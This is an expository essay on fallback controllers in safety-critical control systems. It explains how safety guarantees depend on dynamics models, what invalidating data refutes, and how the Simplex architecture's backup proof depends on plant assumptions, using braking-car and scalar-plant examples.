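# Safe fallback control after the assumed dynamics model has failed

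## What a safety guarantee assumes about dynamics, and what invalidation removes

Safe fallback control concerns what a machine should do once its usual controller has become unreliable. A controller is a device or program that turns measurements into commands, such as an autopilot or a neural network that steers a robot. Engineers call the physical system it controls, such as a car or a chemical reactor, the plant. Where a failure such as a collision is unacceptable, they try to prove in advance that the controller will prevent it. Because nobody can write down everything that affects a real plant, the proof relies on a dynamics model, which consists of a rule that gives the plant's next state, or its rate of change, from its current state and the command it receives, and a bound on the rule's error. When observations show that the model is wrong, the usual remedy is to switch to a fallback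 controller, but the case for trusting the fallback also rests on a model.

A well-known fallback system saved an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) recounts the episode and describes a family of such designs, including the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor overrides the main controller (in the F-16's case, the pilot) when safety requires it. Deciding when to intervene requires predicting the flight path, which requires a model of the aircraft.

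### States, disturbances and safe sets

The state x is a list of numbers that is enough to predict the plant's behaviour. For a car driving straight towards a wall, two will do: the gap to the wall and the speed. The input u is the controller's command, here how hard to brake. Time runs in short steps numbered k, and the model is

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k), with w(k) in W.

The function f gives the predicted next state. The disturbance w is the difference between the predicted and actual next states, and the uncertainty set W contains every difference that the guarantee allows for. For example, f might predict that full braking slows the car by 0.7 m/s every tenth of a second, and W might contain errors of up to 0.1 m/s either way.

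In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) use the disturbance to represent wind, motor wear and errors in f. They also point out that for any recorded history, some choice of f and W will fit it. In the extreme case, f contributes nothing and W contains every possible state. No observation could contradict such a model, but it also implies no useful safety property.

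The safe set contains the states that violate no safety constraint now. For the car, these are the states in which it has not hit the wall. This condition is weak enough to include Hobbs and colleagues' example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The recoverable set contains the states from which a given fallback, under given assumptions, keeps the plant in the safe set forever. If the fallback is full braking, with a deceleration of at least a, a car at speed v and distance d from the wall is in the recoverable set when v² ≤ 2ad. A robust invariant set is one that a controller can keep the state inside for every disturbance in W. The states with v² ≤ 2ad form such a set because each metre travelled under full braking lowers 2ad by 2a and v² by at least as much, so the inequality holds until the car stops.

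Hobbs et al. and Hsu et al. both use "constraint set" for the states that currently violate no constraint, and reserve "safe set" for those from which the plant can avoid violations indefinitely.

Safe reinforcement learning uses these sets to restrict a learned controller. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing inputs, by trial and error against a numerical reward. The trials will include dangerous inputs unless something stops them, so researchers put a safety filter between the policy and the plant. At each step, the filter computes every next state that the proposed input could lead to under the disturbances in W. If all of these states lie in the robust invariant set, the filter passes the input. Otherwise, it substitutes the fallback's input. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) bases this test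 on the smallest safety margin that the controller can maintain against the worst disturbances, and the filter passes an input if that margin stays at zero or above.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a plant with a perfect safety filter never leaves the invariant set during training, whatever policies the learning algorithm tries. They also assume that every training episode starts inside the set and that the plant's dynamics do not change over time. The perfect filter is a strong assumption, because it has to identify exactly the inputs that could lead out of the set.

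Some recent methods learn the model as well. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a dynamics model to data and trains the filter only on trajectories simulated with that model. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, and calibrates the uncertainty set from data too. Learning the model helps where nobody can write down the physics, but a gap in the data can then affect both the model and the filter.

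### Guarantees as implications

A safety guarantee is conditional on its assumptions. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) opens with "Suppose Assumptions 1-3 hold". Under those assumptions, with probability at least 1 − 2δ for a small δ, every policy that the algorithm classes as safe keeps its expected cost within a set limit. The 2δ allowance for failure does not include the chance that one of the assumptions is false.

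A safety guarantee sets out the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure, as Hsu and colleagues explain in reply to critics who think guarantees aim at an impossible "absolute safety". In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) call the dependence of all such guarantees on the model's validity a fundamental limitation of model-based safety analysis. Robust control is the theory of designing one controller for a whole set of possible plants. Smith and Doyle (1992) write in *Model Validation* that its results establish nothing about the stability of the actual physical system.

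When the "if" part of a guarantee is false, the guarantee no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. A driver whose brakes are weaker than the manual states may still stop in time. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) notes that engineers routinely use Newtonian mechanics, which is strictly false, and get valid predictions wherever its errors have no significant effect on the quantity they care about. But Fisac and colleagues showed that a false assumption can also lead to a crash, using a small quadrotor that was learning to fly up and down near the ground. When they switched on a fan, which added a disturbance the quadrotor had never encountered, it could hit the ground even under a robust safety policy. A version that checked its guarantee against incoming data detected the mismatch and kept away from the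 affected region.

### A braking car at three assumption levels

Suppose a car is travelling at a speed v of 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a flat road when its controller commands full braking. At a constant deceleration a, it stops after v²/(2a) metres. The table lists three sets of assumptions, each weaker than the last. All three include the assumptions that the brakes act immediately and that nothing pushes the car forward.

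| Level | Assumption about full braking | What follows from 20 m/s | With an obstacle 60 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deceleration of at least 6 m/s² | The car stops in about 33 m | It stops with about 27 m to spare |
| 2 | Deceleration of at least 2 m/s² | The car stops in 100 m | It may hit the obstacle at up to about 13 m/s |
| 3 | The brakes never add speed | The car travels at most 20 m each second | It may hit the obstacle at up to 20 m/s, but not within the first 3 seconds |

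Each step down the table widens W. If f predicts that the car loses 0.7 m/s every tenth of a second, level 1 allows a shortfall of up to 0.1 m/s, level 2 up to 0.5 m/s, and level 3 up to 0.7 m/s, which means no braking. A car that satisfies level 1 also satisfies the other two levels. The level 3 guarantee is therefore the hardest to refute, but it is also the least informative because it implies no stopping distance. With the obstacle 60 m ahead, the car is in the recoverable set only at level 1. At level 3, a car moving towards the obstacle is outside the recoverable set at every distance.

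### What an invalidating observation refutes

An invalidation is an observation that no behaviour permitted by the model and its uncertainty set can explain. Smith and Doyle wrote that it is "never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it". Their test takes a model and a record of the plant's inputs and outputs, and searches for a noise signal and a model error, both within their stated bounds, that would together have produced exactly that record. If no such pair exists, the data have invalidated the model. If one does, the model is consistent with the record, but a later experiment may still refute it.

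They also suggested running the test continuously while the plant operates. Gradual wear would appear as a slow rise in the error needed to explain the data, and a sudden fault as a jump. Later researchers made the search practical for particular kinds of plant. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) treats plants that switch between several simple modes, and expresses the test as an optimisation problem over the unknown states and noise. If that problem has no solution, the model could not have generated the data.

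What such a result refutes is a whole bundle of assumptions. Take the car at level 1, with a speedometer that is supposed to be accurate to within 0.1 m/s. After half a second of full braking the speed should have fallen from 20 m/s to 17 or less. The speedometer reads 18.5. Something is wrong, but at least three different faults would give exactly this reading:

- The brakes deliver only 3 m/s². The error bound was wrong, and the car needs about 67 m to stop.
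- The brakes deliver 6 m/s² after a delay of a quarter of a second, which f leaves out. The form of the model was wrong, and the car needs about 38 m.
- The brakes work as assumed, and the speedometer shows the speed of a quarter of a second ago. The sensor assumption was wrong, and the car still stops in about 33 m.

With the obstacle 60 m ahead, only weak brakes lead to a collision. The engineer cannot tell from the single reading which fault has occurred. Smith and Doyle describe the same ambiguity more generally, noting that an engineer can often attribute the whole misfit to either noise or model error, and has to run many experiments to separate the two.

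Oliver and colleagues simulated a mass on a spring, slowed by a damper whose resistance changed over time. They fitted a model with constant damping to noisy readings of the mass's position. They ruled the model invalid for prediction because several readings fell far out in the tail of its predictions, at a credibility of about one in a million or less. Yet the model's estimate of the spring's stiffness was 2.95, close to the true value of 3.0, and its errors in position were not especially large. The data invalidated only the combination of the physical model and its description of uncertainty, and the same physical model could make valid predictions with a better description of uncertainty.

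Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* defines diagnosis as finding the components whose abnormal behaviour would explain a discrepancy between expected and observed behaviour. In research on fault diagnosis, a conflict is a set of components that cannot all be free of faults, given the observations (*How should I compute my candidates?*, 2022). The same idea applies to assumptions. In the car, the minimum deceleration, the instant response and the accurate speedometer form a conflict. Giving up any one of these assumptions removes the conflict.

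If the engineer has independent reasons to trust the speedometer and the instant response, the assumed minimum deceleration must come down. Econometricians have a similar problem with statistical models that the data refute. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) weakens an assumption gradually and calls the smallest relaxation that the data do not refute the falsification point. Two speed readings, each uncertain by 0.1 m/s, put the car's average deceleration between 2.6 and 3.4 m/s², so the falsification point is 3.4 m/s², an optimistic figure for a fallback. *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (2025) distinguishes the smallest uncertainty that could explain the data from an uncertainty wide enough to cover every explanation the data permit. For the car, the wider choice means 2.6 m/s² if the braking was steady. Both figures describe only the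 road the car has already covered. Level 2 lies below them and leaves some margin, though a patch of ice further on could refute it as well.

### Surviving claims and sound fallback claims

A surviving claim is a conditional guarantee whose assumptions are consistent with the invalidating data. Data usually contradict a combination of assumptions, so the engineer has to test all of a claim's assumptions together. After the reading of 18.5 m/s, the guarantees at levels 2 and 3 survive, even if we also assume that the speedometer is accurate.

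This bar is low, because two guarantees can both survive even when their assumptions cannot all be true together. An engineer who blames the speedometer can keep the level 1 guarantee, since the reading is consistent with strong brakes if the speedometer may be wrong. A colleague who trusts the speedometer can drop to level 2 and keep a guarantee that depends on the speedometer. A fallback that used one guarantee for braking and the other for timing would rely on a combination of assumptions that the data have already refuted.

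A sound fallback claim is a surviving claim whose safety property follows from its remaining stated assumptions alone. For example, the level 2 claim that brakes of at least 2 m/s² stop the car within 100 m is unsound if it omits the condition that the brakes act at once. With a delay of a quarter of a second, the car travels 5 m before it begins to slow, and it may need 105 m to stop. The engineer can restore the condition, or allow for a delay of up to a quarter of a second and claim 105 m.

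## Why every fallback rests on some model

If the braking car falls back on level 2 and then reaches ice, where it slows by only 1 m/s², the data refute the fallback's model as well. The engineer then needs another fallback with a weaker assumption, and a later observation may refute that one too. Philosophers call such a sequence a regress. The argument that no fallback escapes it has three premises:

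1. Any claim that a plant will stay safe needs a premise linking the controller's inputs to the plant's future states.
2. A fallback is a controller, and anyone who relies on it for safety makes a claim of this kind.
3. The data that refuted the first model do not by themselves establish another.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, gives a self-driving example in which monitors check whether the main world model's assumptions still hold, and backup systems take over if they do not. The backup systems have their own world models, with weaker assumptions, and only have to meet a more restricted safety specification. There can be several levels of backup, but the last level also has assumptions and no fallback if they fail.

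### Why a record of past behaviour is not enough

Fisac and colleagues argue that guarantees about how a system will evolve inevitably require some knowledge of the causal mechanisms that govern it. A short construction shows why. Suppose an engineer has recorded the states x(0) to x(N) and the inputs u(0) to u(N−1), and the controller is about to apply some input u*. Choose any unsafe state z, such as the car touching the wall, and define a plant F by two rules:

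- F(k, x(k), u(k)) = x(k+1) for every step k before N, so F reproduces the whole record.
- F(N, x, u) = z for every state x and input u, so the next state is unsafe.

F is consistent with everything in the record. However long the engineer studies the data before choosing u*, that input still sends the plant to z under F. The record alone therefore cannot guarantee that any given input is safe, including full braking.

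F changes its behaviour at step N, but a fixed physical law can also send the plant to z from x(N) under u*, as long as that combination is new. A moving car almost never repeats its exact position and speed, so the combination is almost always new. Requiring the law to be continuous does not exclude such a law, because a continuous curve can pass through any finite set of recorded points and one more. To exclude F, the engineer needs a number that a finite record does not supply, such as a limit on how far the state can move in one step.

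The construction does not make a crash likely. To hit a wall 60 m away within a tenth of a second, a car would have to travel at 600 m/s or more, which we know cars cannot do. That knowledge is a crude dynamics model. Other surprises, such as a burst brake hose, are consistent with everything we know about cars.

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves a similar result even for linear plants, whose equations have a simple, fixed form. An attacker may have falsified some of the recorded outputs, and the engineer wants to keep one of those outputs within fixed limits. Under mild conditions, some linear plant that fits the data will break the limits, though the true plant may well respect them, so no design rule that uses only the dataset can guarantee that the output stays within them.

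Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of induction. *The Problem of Induction* (Henderson) describes Nelson Goodman's version, in which an object is "grue" if it is green when observed before some time t and blue otherwise. Every emerald found to be green before t is also grue, so the same observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which lead to different predictions after t. F is analogous to a grue emerald because it behaves normally up to step N and differently from then on.

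Methods for learning a plant's dynamics safely must exclude such plants from the start. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) counts a starting state as safe only if the plant would stay in the safe region under every system consistent with the available information. If that information were only a record, F would be one of those systems and no starting state would qualify. The method therefore starts from a limited set of candidate systems.

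### The prediction behind a fallback

Justifying a switch to a fallback requires a prediction, even when the fallback is as simple as full braking or levelling an aircraft's wings. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that each keep a fallback in reserve, and defines a fallback by where it takes the plant. The fallback must keep the plant in a terminal set once it is there, such as the states in which a car is stopped clear of an obstacle. From any state near this set, the fallback must also bring the plant into it within a fixed time, without letting the plant leave the safe set on the way.

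Both conditions concern future states, which Kim and colleagues compute from the equation ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f describes how the plant moves without input, and g describes the effect of the input. If f or g changes, the same fallback has a different recoverable set. With full braking as the fallback, the car at 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle is inside the recoverable set if its brakes decelerate it at 6 m/s², but outside it if they decelerate it at 3 m/s².

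The filters also use this prediction to determine when to switch. Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the primary controller followed by the fallback, and lets the primary controller act only if the simulated path stays safe and ends in the terminal set. Gatekeeper searches for the longest time the primary controller can run before the fallback must start. If the model overestimates the braking force, both filters will switch too late. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action appear acceptable, and this applies to the fallback's actions too.

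Some papers state the fallback's assumption explicitly. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) requires a fallback that keeps the plant in its terminal set for every value of the unknown parameters in a given set Θ. If the true parameters lie outside Θ, the guarantee does not apply. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) likewise limits a verified safe controller's properties to "a defined operating envelope".

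An engineer could avoid the regress by installing a fallback and claiming nothing about it, but would then have no stated reason to switch to it. Even to claim that braking is safer than carrying on, the engineer must compare two possible futures, which requires a model.

### What refuting a model leaves open

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) discusses software that builds a controller from a formula of the form "assumptions → guarantees". Such a formula is true whenever the assumptions are false, whatever the controller does. The paper's example is a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If a 101st plane arrives, the system could stop serving every plane and still satisfy its specification. The extra planes show that the assumption was false, but not how many more will come or how many the system can still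 handle.

The philosopher Karl Popper tried to explain science using only deductive reasoning, in which observations can refute a theory but never support its predictions. Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* cites Wesley Salmon's reply that scientists who kept strictly to Popper's rules could not make predictions at all. An engineer who knows only that a model has failed cannot make predictions either. In the braking car example, a single speed reading was consistent with three different faults.

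Refuting one model establishes another if the engineer already knows that one of the two is correct, but the refuting data did not provide that knowledge. If the refuted model's uncertainty set W1 lies inside the fallback's larger set W2, then "W1 or W2 holds" means the same as "W2 holds", which is what the fallback assumes.

### Testing, physical limits and weaker assumptions

A fallback still rests on a model even if engineers have tested it. Suppose the car has made a thousand emergency stops on a test track, all within 40 m. A plant like F could reproduce this finite record exactly. The stops support a prediction only if the car now responds as it did on the track. As Henderson explains, David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that using past success to justify this assumption is circular, because any argument from past success already presupposes that the future will resemble the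 past.

Engineers can usually set Hume's argument aside because they have no particular reason to think the plant has changed. After an invalidation they do have a reason, because the brakes have just behaved in a way the tests never showed. Tests may also miss features of the real plant from the start. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a Simplex design that had to keep sideways deviation below one metre. The design was safe in simulation, but physical trials revealed dynamics that the model left out, and it needed extra safety margins.

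Tests are still evidence, especially if they reproduce the fault. Stopping a car repeatedly with one brake circuit disconnected would help predict how a car with damaged brakes will behave, but would not prove it. Zheng and colleagues likewise write that a threshold estimated from testing is not a formal safety guarantee.

Physics limits what any plant can do, but applying a physical law to a car requires facts such as the car's mass and the slope of the road. Someone who accepts the conservation of energy may still reasonably doubt that the road is level.

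One way to try to end the regress is to assume less about the dynamics. In *Guaranteed Reachability for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Ornik (2019) considers an aircraft that has suffered serious damage, in an extreme case the loss of a wing. The old flight model no longer applies, but the pilot must choose an airport that the aircraft can certainly reach. Ornik assumes only that the pilot knows how the aircraft responds at its present state and how quickly that response can vary from one state to another. He then looks for the states that the aircraft could reach under every set of dynamics consistent with this knowledge.

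In one dimension, the calculation is short. Let the plant's velocity be f(x) + G(x)u, with u between −1 and 1, and let x = 0 be the present state. The values f(0) and G(0) are known. Over a distance |x|, f can change by at most L_f|x| and G by at most L_G|x|. The velocities that the controller can certainly produce at x are then those within r(x) of f(0), where

r(x) = |G(0)| − (L_f + L_G)|x|.

Suppose the input can change the velocity by 10 m/s in either direction at the start, and L_f + L_G is 0.01 m/s per metre. The guaranteed range of velocities shrinks to the single value f(0) at 1,000 m, and beyond that distance no velocity is certain. If the two limits double, this happens at 500 m. With no limits at all, the guarantee covers only the starting point, which matches how F was constructed. Ornik notes that the limits need not be tight and may come from basic knowledge of physics, but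 the pilot still has to assume that they hold for the damaged aircraft.

Other work on "unknown" dynamics also makes assumptions. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024) first builds a model of the plant and then guarantees safety against errors within a bounded set. *Safety-Constrained Learning and Control using Scarce Data and Reciprocal Barriers* (2021) deals with abrupt changes such as unexpected failures. It assumes little more than that the dynamics are locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state they vary at a limited rate, which can be unknown. F does not directly refute this method, because F moves the plant to an unsafe state in a single step, while the method's controller corrects the plant continuously. The method still requires some knowledge of how the plant responds to inputs. In one special case, the inputs are known to push the state in broadly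 the right direction; otherwise, the method estimates their effect from data gathered on the current run.

A fallback with weaker assumptions is less likely to need another fallback behind it, because fewer observations can refute those assumptions. Only an assumption that no observation could refute would remove the need entirely, and no guarantee about the system's behavior could follow from it.

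### Places to stop

Engineers build a finite number of fallbacks, so the last one rests on an assumption that no further fallback covers. They can base that fallback on a well-supported physical bound, make a weaker guarantee, or state a probability that the assumption holds.

Norton's account of induction supports relying on physical bounds. He argues that particular facts, rather than a universal rule, justify each inference from past to future, and that further facts support those facts. Tracing this support back leads through ordinary scientific results, and Norton thinks this is harmless. A limit on tyre grip, for example, rests on laboratory tests of rubber and on measurements from many other cars. A speedometer reading that refutes a braking figure of 6 m/s² casts no doubt on any of this evidence.

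Henderson reports disagreement about how much Norton's argument achieves. Elliott Sober thinks the regress still leads to scepticism, whereas Samir Okasha suggests that an infinite regress may be less bad than a vicious circle. Norton's argument also concerns mature sciences, in which many results support one another. Scientists know a great deal about rubber, but the engineer may know very little about a particular car whose brakes have just failed. Bloem and colleagues recommend scepticism about assumptions about how components behave when they interact physically with their environment. A physical bound is a good place to stop the regress if its support does not depend on the failed model and there is reason to think the bound still applies to the damaged plant.

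Promising less reduces what the engineer has to assume. In the flight control example, Bloem and colleagues would rather the system ignore the 101st plane or respond a little more slowly than stop serving all planes. But some assumption remains. Even the level 3 promise for the braking car requires that the brakes do not add speed.

The third option is to state a probability. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) assumes that the model's error stays within its set at every step with probability at least p. If it does, the proof gives safety with probability 1, so the plant is safe with probability at least p. This bound on safety is therefore the assumed bound on the model's error holding. Norton objects that probability does not escape the problem of induction, because using it to measure evidence also needs a justification,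 and he considers all the standard ones circular. A more practical problem is that the probability changes once the primary model has failed.

### How often the fallback's assumption fails when it matters

Suppose the primary controller relies on the uncertainty set W1 and the fallback relies on a larger set W2 that contains it. The engineer has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.99 that W1 holds and 0.999 that W2 holds. If these credences are accurate, 10,000 journeys divide as follows:

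| What holds | Journeys |
|---|---|
| W1, and therefore W2 | 9,900 |
| W2 but not W1 | 90 |
| Neither | 10 |

If the monitor detects every failure of W1 and raises no false alarms, the car needs its fallback on 100 of these journeys. W2 holds on 90 of them:

P(W2 | not W1) = (0.999 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.01 = 0.9.

The fallback's assumption, W2, fails on one in ten of the journeys where the car needs the fallback, which is 100 times the headline rate of one in 1,000. Because W1 lies inside W2, W2 can fail only when W1 has failed. All ten of W2's failures therefore fall within the 100 journeys on which the fallback takes over.

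In general, the failure rate rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p₁), where p₁ is the credence in W1. A better primary model makes this factor larger. If p₁ rises to 0.998 and the credence in W2 stays at 0.999, then W2 holds in only half the cases where W1 fails. The car is no more dangerous overall, since both assumptions still fail on ten journeys in 10,000, but the engineer has less reason to trust the fallback when it takes over. With p₁ at 0.99, the engineer would need a starting credence of 0.99999 in W2 to have a credence of 0.999 in it when the fallback takes over. Henderson describes a similar distinction, due to Ian Hacking, between a method that is "usually right" and a conclusion that is "credible on each occasion of use".

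The figure of 0.9 is the probability that the assumption is true. The probability of staying safe may be higher, since a false assumption does not always lead to a crash. Likewise, in Fisac and colleagues' work on learning quadrotors, the probability of safe behaviour is at least the probability that the disturbance bound is correct.

One method starts with a bound that contains the disturbance at any given state with probability p. During flight, it recalculates this probability as new measurements arrive, and the result is typically no longer p. If the probability falls below a threshold, a safe policy takes over. But that policy was computed from the same bound, so the switch happens when the fallback's own assumption has become doubtful.

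Fisac and colleagues' partial answer is that the safe policy can work even if the bound is wrong at some states. Their analysis assigns each state a safety margin, and states with equal margins form contours, like lines of equal height on a map. If the bound is correct all along one contour between the quadrotor's current state and the edge of the safe region, the policy will keep the quadrotor from crossing that contour. A measurement may refute the bound at one state while the bound remains correct along such a contour. Calculating the probability that such a contour exists is too slow for many robots, so they also offer a faster test that checks only the current state and gives only a local guarantee.

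Further evidence can raise the credence in W2 above 0.9 if it helps distinguish the 90 journeys on which W2 holds from the ten on which it does not. In the braking example, let W1 mean a deceleration of at least 6 m/s² throughout the stop, and W2 at least 2 m/s². Suppose an accurate speedometer would show a deceleration between 2 and 6 m/s² early in the stop on all 90 journeys. On eight of the other ten it would show less than 2 m/s² straight away, and on the remaining two it would at first show a deceleration in the same range as the 90, because the brakes would weaken only later. A reading of 3 m/s² then leaves 90 journeys on which W2 holds and two on which it does not, so the credence in W2 rises to 90/92, or about 0.98.

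Once W1 has failed, the odds that W2 holds are 9 to 1. The reading is five times as likely if W2 holds as if it does not, so the odds become 45 to 1. To restore the original 0.999, the engineer would need evidence 111 times as likely if W2 holds as if it does not. If the test-track stops already went into the figure of 0.999, they cannot also raise the 0.9, because that would count the same evidence twice. Stops with undamaged brakes add little anyway, because they do not show how the brakes behave once W1 has failed. Tests on damaged brakes are more useful, and so is a separate sensor, unless the same fault affects both sensors.

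These calculations also depend on the engineer's list of ways W2 could fail. If the list leaves out brakes that weaken as they heat up, the reading of 3 m/s² will seem more reassuring than it should. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that better calibration, the matching of stated probabilities to observed frequencies, cannot recover a hazard the model omits.

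## The Simplex backup controller and what it assumes about the plant

The best-known fallback design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents its original purpose, which was to let engineers safely change a plant's control software while the plant was running and had little to do with wrong dynamics models. New software may contain bugs, so a simpler controller that the engineers already trust stays installed and takes over if the new one misbehaves. Another paper by the same group, *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), demonstrates the method on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.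 Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

Simplex protects a plant from bad commands. Its safety proof uses one fixed dynamics model, so a change in the plant can break the guarantee even when all the software works.

### How control passes to the backup

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a backup controller and a decision module. The advanced controller runs the plant in normal operation. It may be anything from new code to a neural network, and it does not need to be verified. The backup controller is simple enough to verify, and engineers have computed a recoverable set for it. The decision module selects which controller runs the plant.

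Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, arrange each control period, typically a fraction of a second, as follows:

1. The backup controller reads the state and places its command in the actuator's buffer.
2. The advanced controller computes its own command.
3. The decision module tests whether the advanced controller's command is safe.
4. If the command passes, it replaces the backup's command in the buffer. Otherwise the backup's command stays there.

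Because the backup runs first, a safe command is already waiting if the advanced controller crashes or takes too long.

The test has two common versions. The simpler one lets the advanced controller run while the state is inside the recoverable set, and switches to the backup when the state nears the boundary. The other, as in model predictive shielding, simulates one more period of the advanced controller followed by the backup, and switches immediately if the predicted path contains an unsafe state. Both versions rely on the same inductive safety argument. The plant starts in the recoverable set, and the decision module accepts a command only if the backup could still recover afterwards, so the plant never reaches a state from which the backup would fail.

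This argument does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main advantages of such designs.

### Computing the recoverable set

Yang, Islam and colleagues note in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* that the earliest switching conditions came from Lyapunov theory. To prove with this theory that a plant settles down, engineers find a quantity that always decreases, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction.

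The calculation starts from a linear model of the plant near its normal operating point:

ẋ = Ax + Bu.

The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, and B describes the effect of the input. The backup is a linear controller u = Kx, where K is a matrix of fixed gains, so under the backup the plant follows ẋ = (A + BK)x. The decreasing quantity is V(x) = x'Px, where x' is the state written as a row and P is a symmetric matrix chosen so that V is positive everywhere except at x = 0. Its rate of change is

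dV/dt = x'[(A + BK)'P + P(A + BK)]x,

and the engineer needs this to be negative for every x other than zero. The states with x'Px ≤ 1 then form an ellipsoid (an ellipse, if the state has two components) that the plant cannot leave while the backup is in control.

The ellipsoid must also satisfy the plant's state and input limits. A state limit c'x ≤ 1 holds everywhere in the ellipsoid if c'P⁻¹c ≤ 1. For a plant with a single input limited to |u| ≤ u_max, the backup's command stays within that limit everywhere in the ellipsoid if KP⁻¹K' ≤ u_max². A change of variables turns all these conditions into linear matrix inequalities, which standard optimisation software can solve to find K and P together. The engineer usually looks for the largest ellipsoid that meets the conditions.

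Abdi and colleagues report that engineers have used this approach for systems as complicated as the automated landing of an F-16. More recent designs add requirements to the same calculation. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) also requires V to shrink by at least a given proportion at each step, so that the backup brings the plant back before a deadline.

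### A plant with one state

A plant with a single number as its state shows what these calculations depend on. Let

ẋ = ax + u, with |u| ≤ 1,

where a is a positive growth rate (not the braking deceleration of the earlier examples). The plant is unstable, like a pole balanced on end that falls faster the further it leans. Let the safe set be |x| ≤ 2.

When x is positive, the strongest correction available is u = −1, which gives ẋ = ax − 1. ẋ is then negative only if x is below 1/a. By symmetry, a controller can bring the plant back to zero only from states with |x| < 1/a. At |x| = 1/a, full correction holds the plant still.

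Suppose the plant is at x = 0.8 and the backup applies full correction:

- If a = 1, the recoverable set is |x| < 1. The state follows x(t) = 1 − 0.2eᵗ and reaches zero after about 1.6 seconds.
- If a = 2, the recoverable set is |x| < 0.5. The state follows x(t) = 0.5 + 0.3e²ᵗ and leaves the safe set after about 0.8 seconds.

In the second case no controller could save the plant, because the input is already at its limit.

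A linear backup u = −kx designed by the ellipsoid method does worse. The condition on V requires k > a, and the actuator limit requires |x| ≤ 1/k, so P = k². With a = 1 and k = 1.2, the ellipsoid is the interval |x| ≤ 0.83. At x = 0.8, V is 1.44 × 0.64, or about 0.92, so the decision module lets the advanced controller continue.

Now suppose a changes to 2. Under the backup, the plant follows ẋ = 2x − 1.2x = 0.8x, so x moves away from zero unless it starts there. From x = 0.4, full correction would still bring the plant back, but this backup would not. A change in the plant can therefore shrink the set of states from which recovery is possible, and can also leave the installed backup unable to recover from some states still in that set.

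Choosing k to maximize the ellipsoid makes this worse. The interval |x| ≤ 1/k is widest when k is only just above a, and then even a small increase in a makes the backup fail. A recovery deadline happens to help. If the backup must shrink x at a rate of at least 0.5 per second, k must be at least 1.5. At k = 1.5, the interval narrows to |x| ≤ 0.67, but the backup works for any a below 1.5.

### What the proof assumes about the plant

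The scalar plant with a = 1 and k = 1.2 also shows how much depends on each of the proof's assumptions.

- The matrices A and B are correct. An error in B can do as much damage as an error in A. If the input has only half its expected effect, the plant is recoverable only when |x| < 0.5, just as if a had doubled.
- The actuator can deliver its full range. If wear reduces the limit on |u| from 1 to 0.7, then x = 0.8 is no longer recoverable.
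- The measured state is the true state. A sensor that reads 0.25 too low shows 0.8 when x is really 1.05, from which no command can bring the plant back. Abdi and colleagues assume explicitly that faults do not alter sensor readings, on which both the backup and the decision module depend.
- The switch happens in time. In the worst case, the advanced controller pushes with u = +1 for a whole control period before the backup takes over. With a period of 0.05 seconds, the switch has to occur by x = 0.74 for the backup to start inside |x| ≤ 0.83. With a period of 0.1 seconds, it has to occur by x = 0.66.
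- The plant stays the same. The proof covers all future time, with a single A and a single B.

The standard decision module does not check the last assumption. It compares the state with the ellipsoid, or with a prediction from the model, but it does not check whether the plant moved as the model predicted. If a changes from 1 to 2 while x is 0.3, the module continues as before, although the observations may already invalidate the model.

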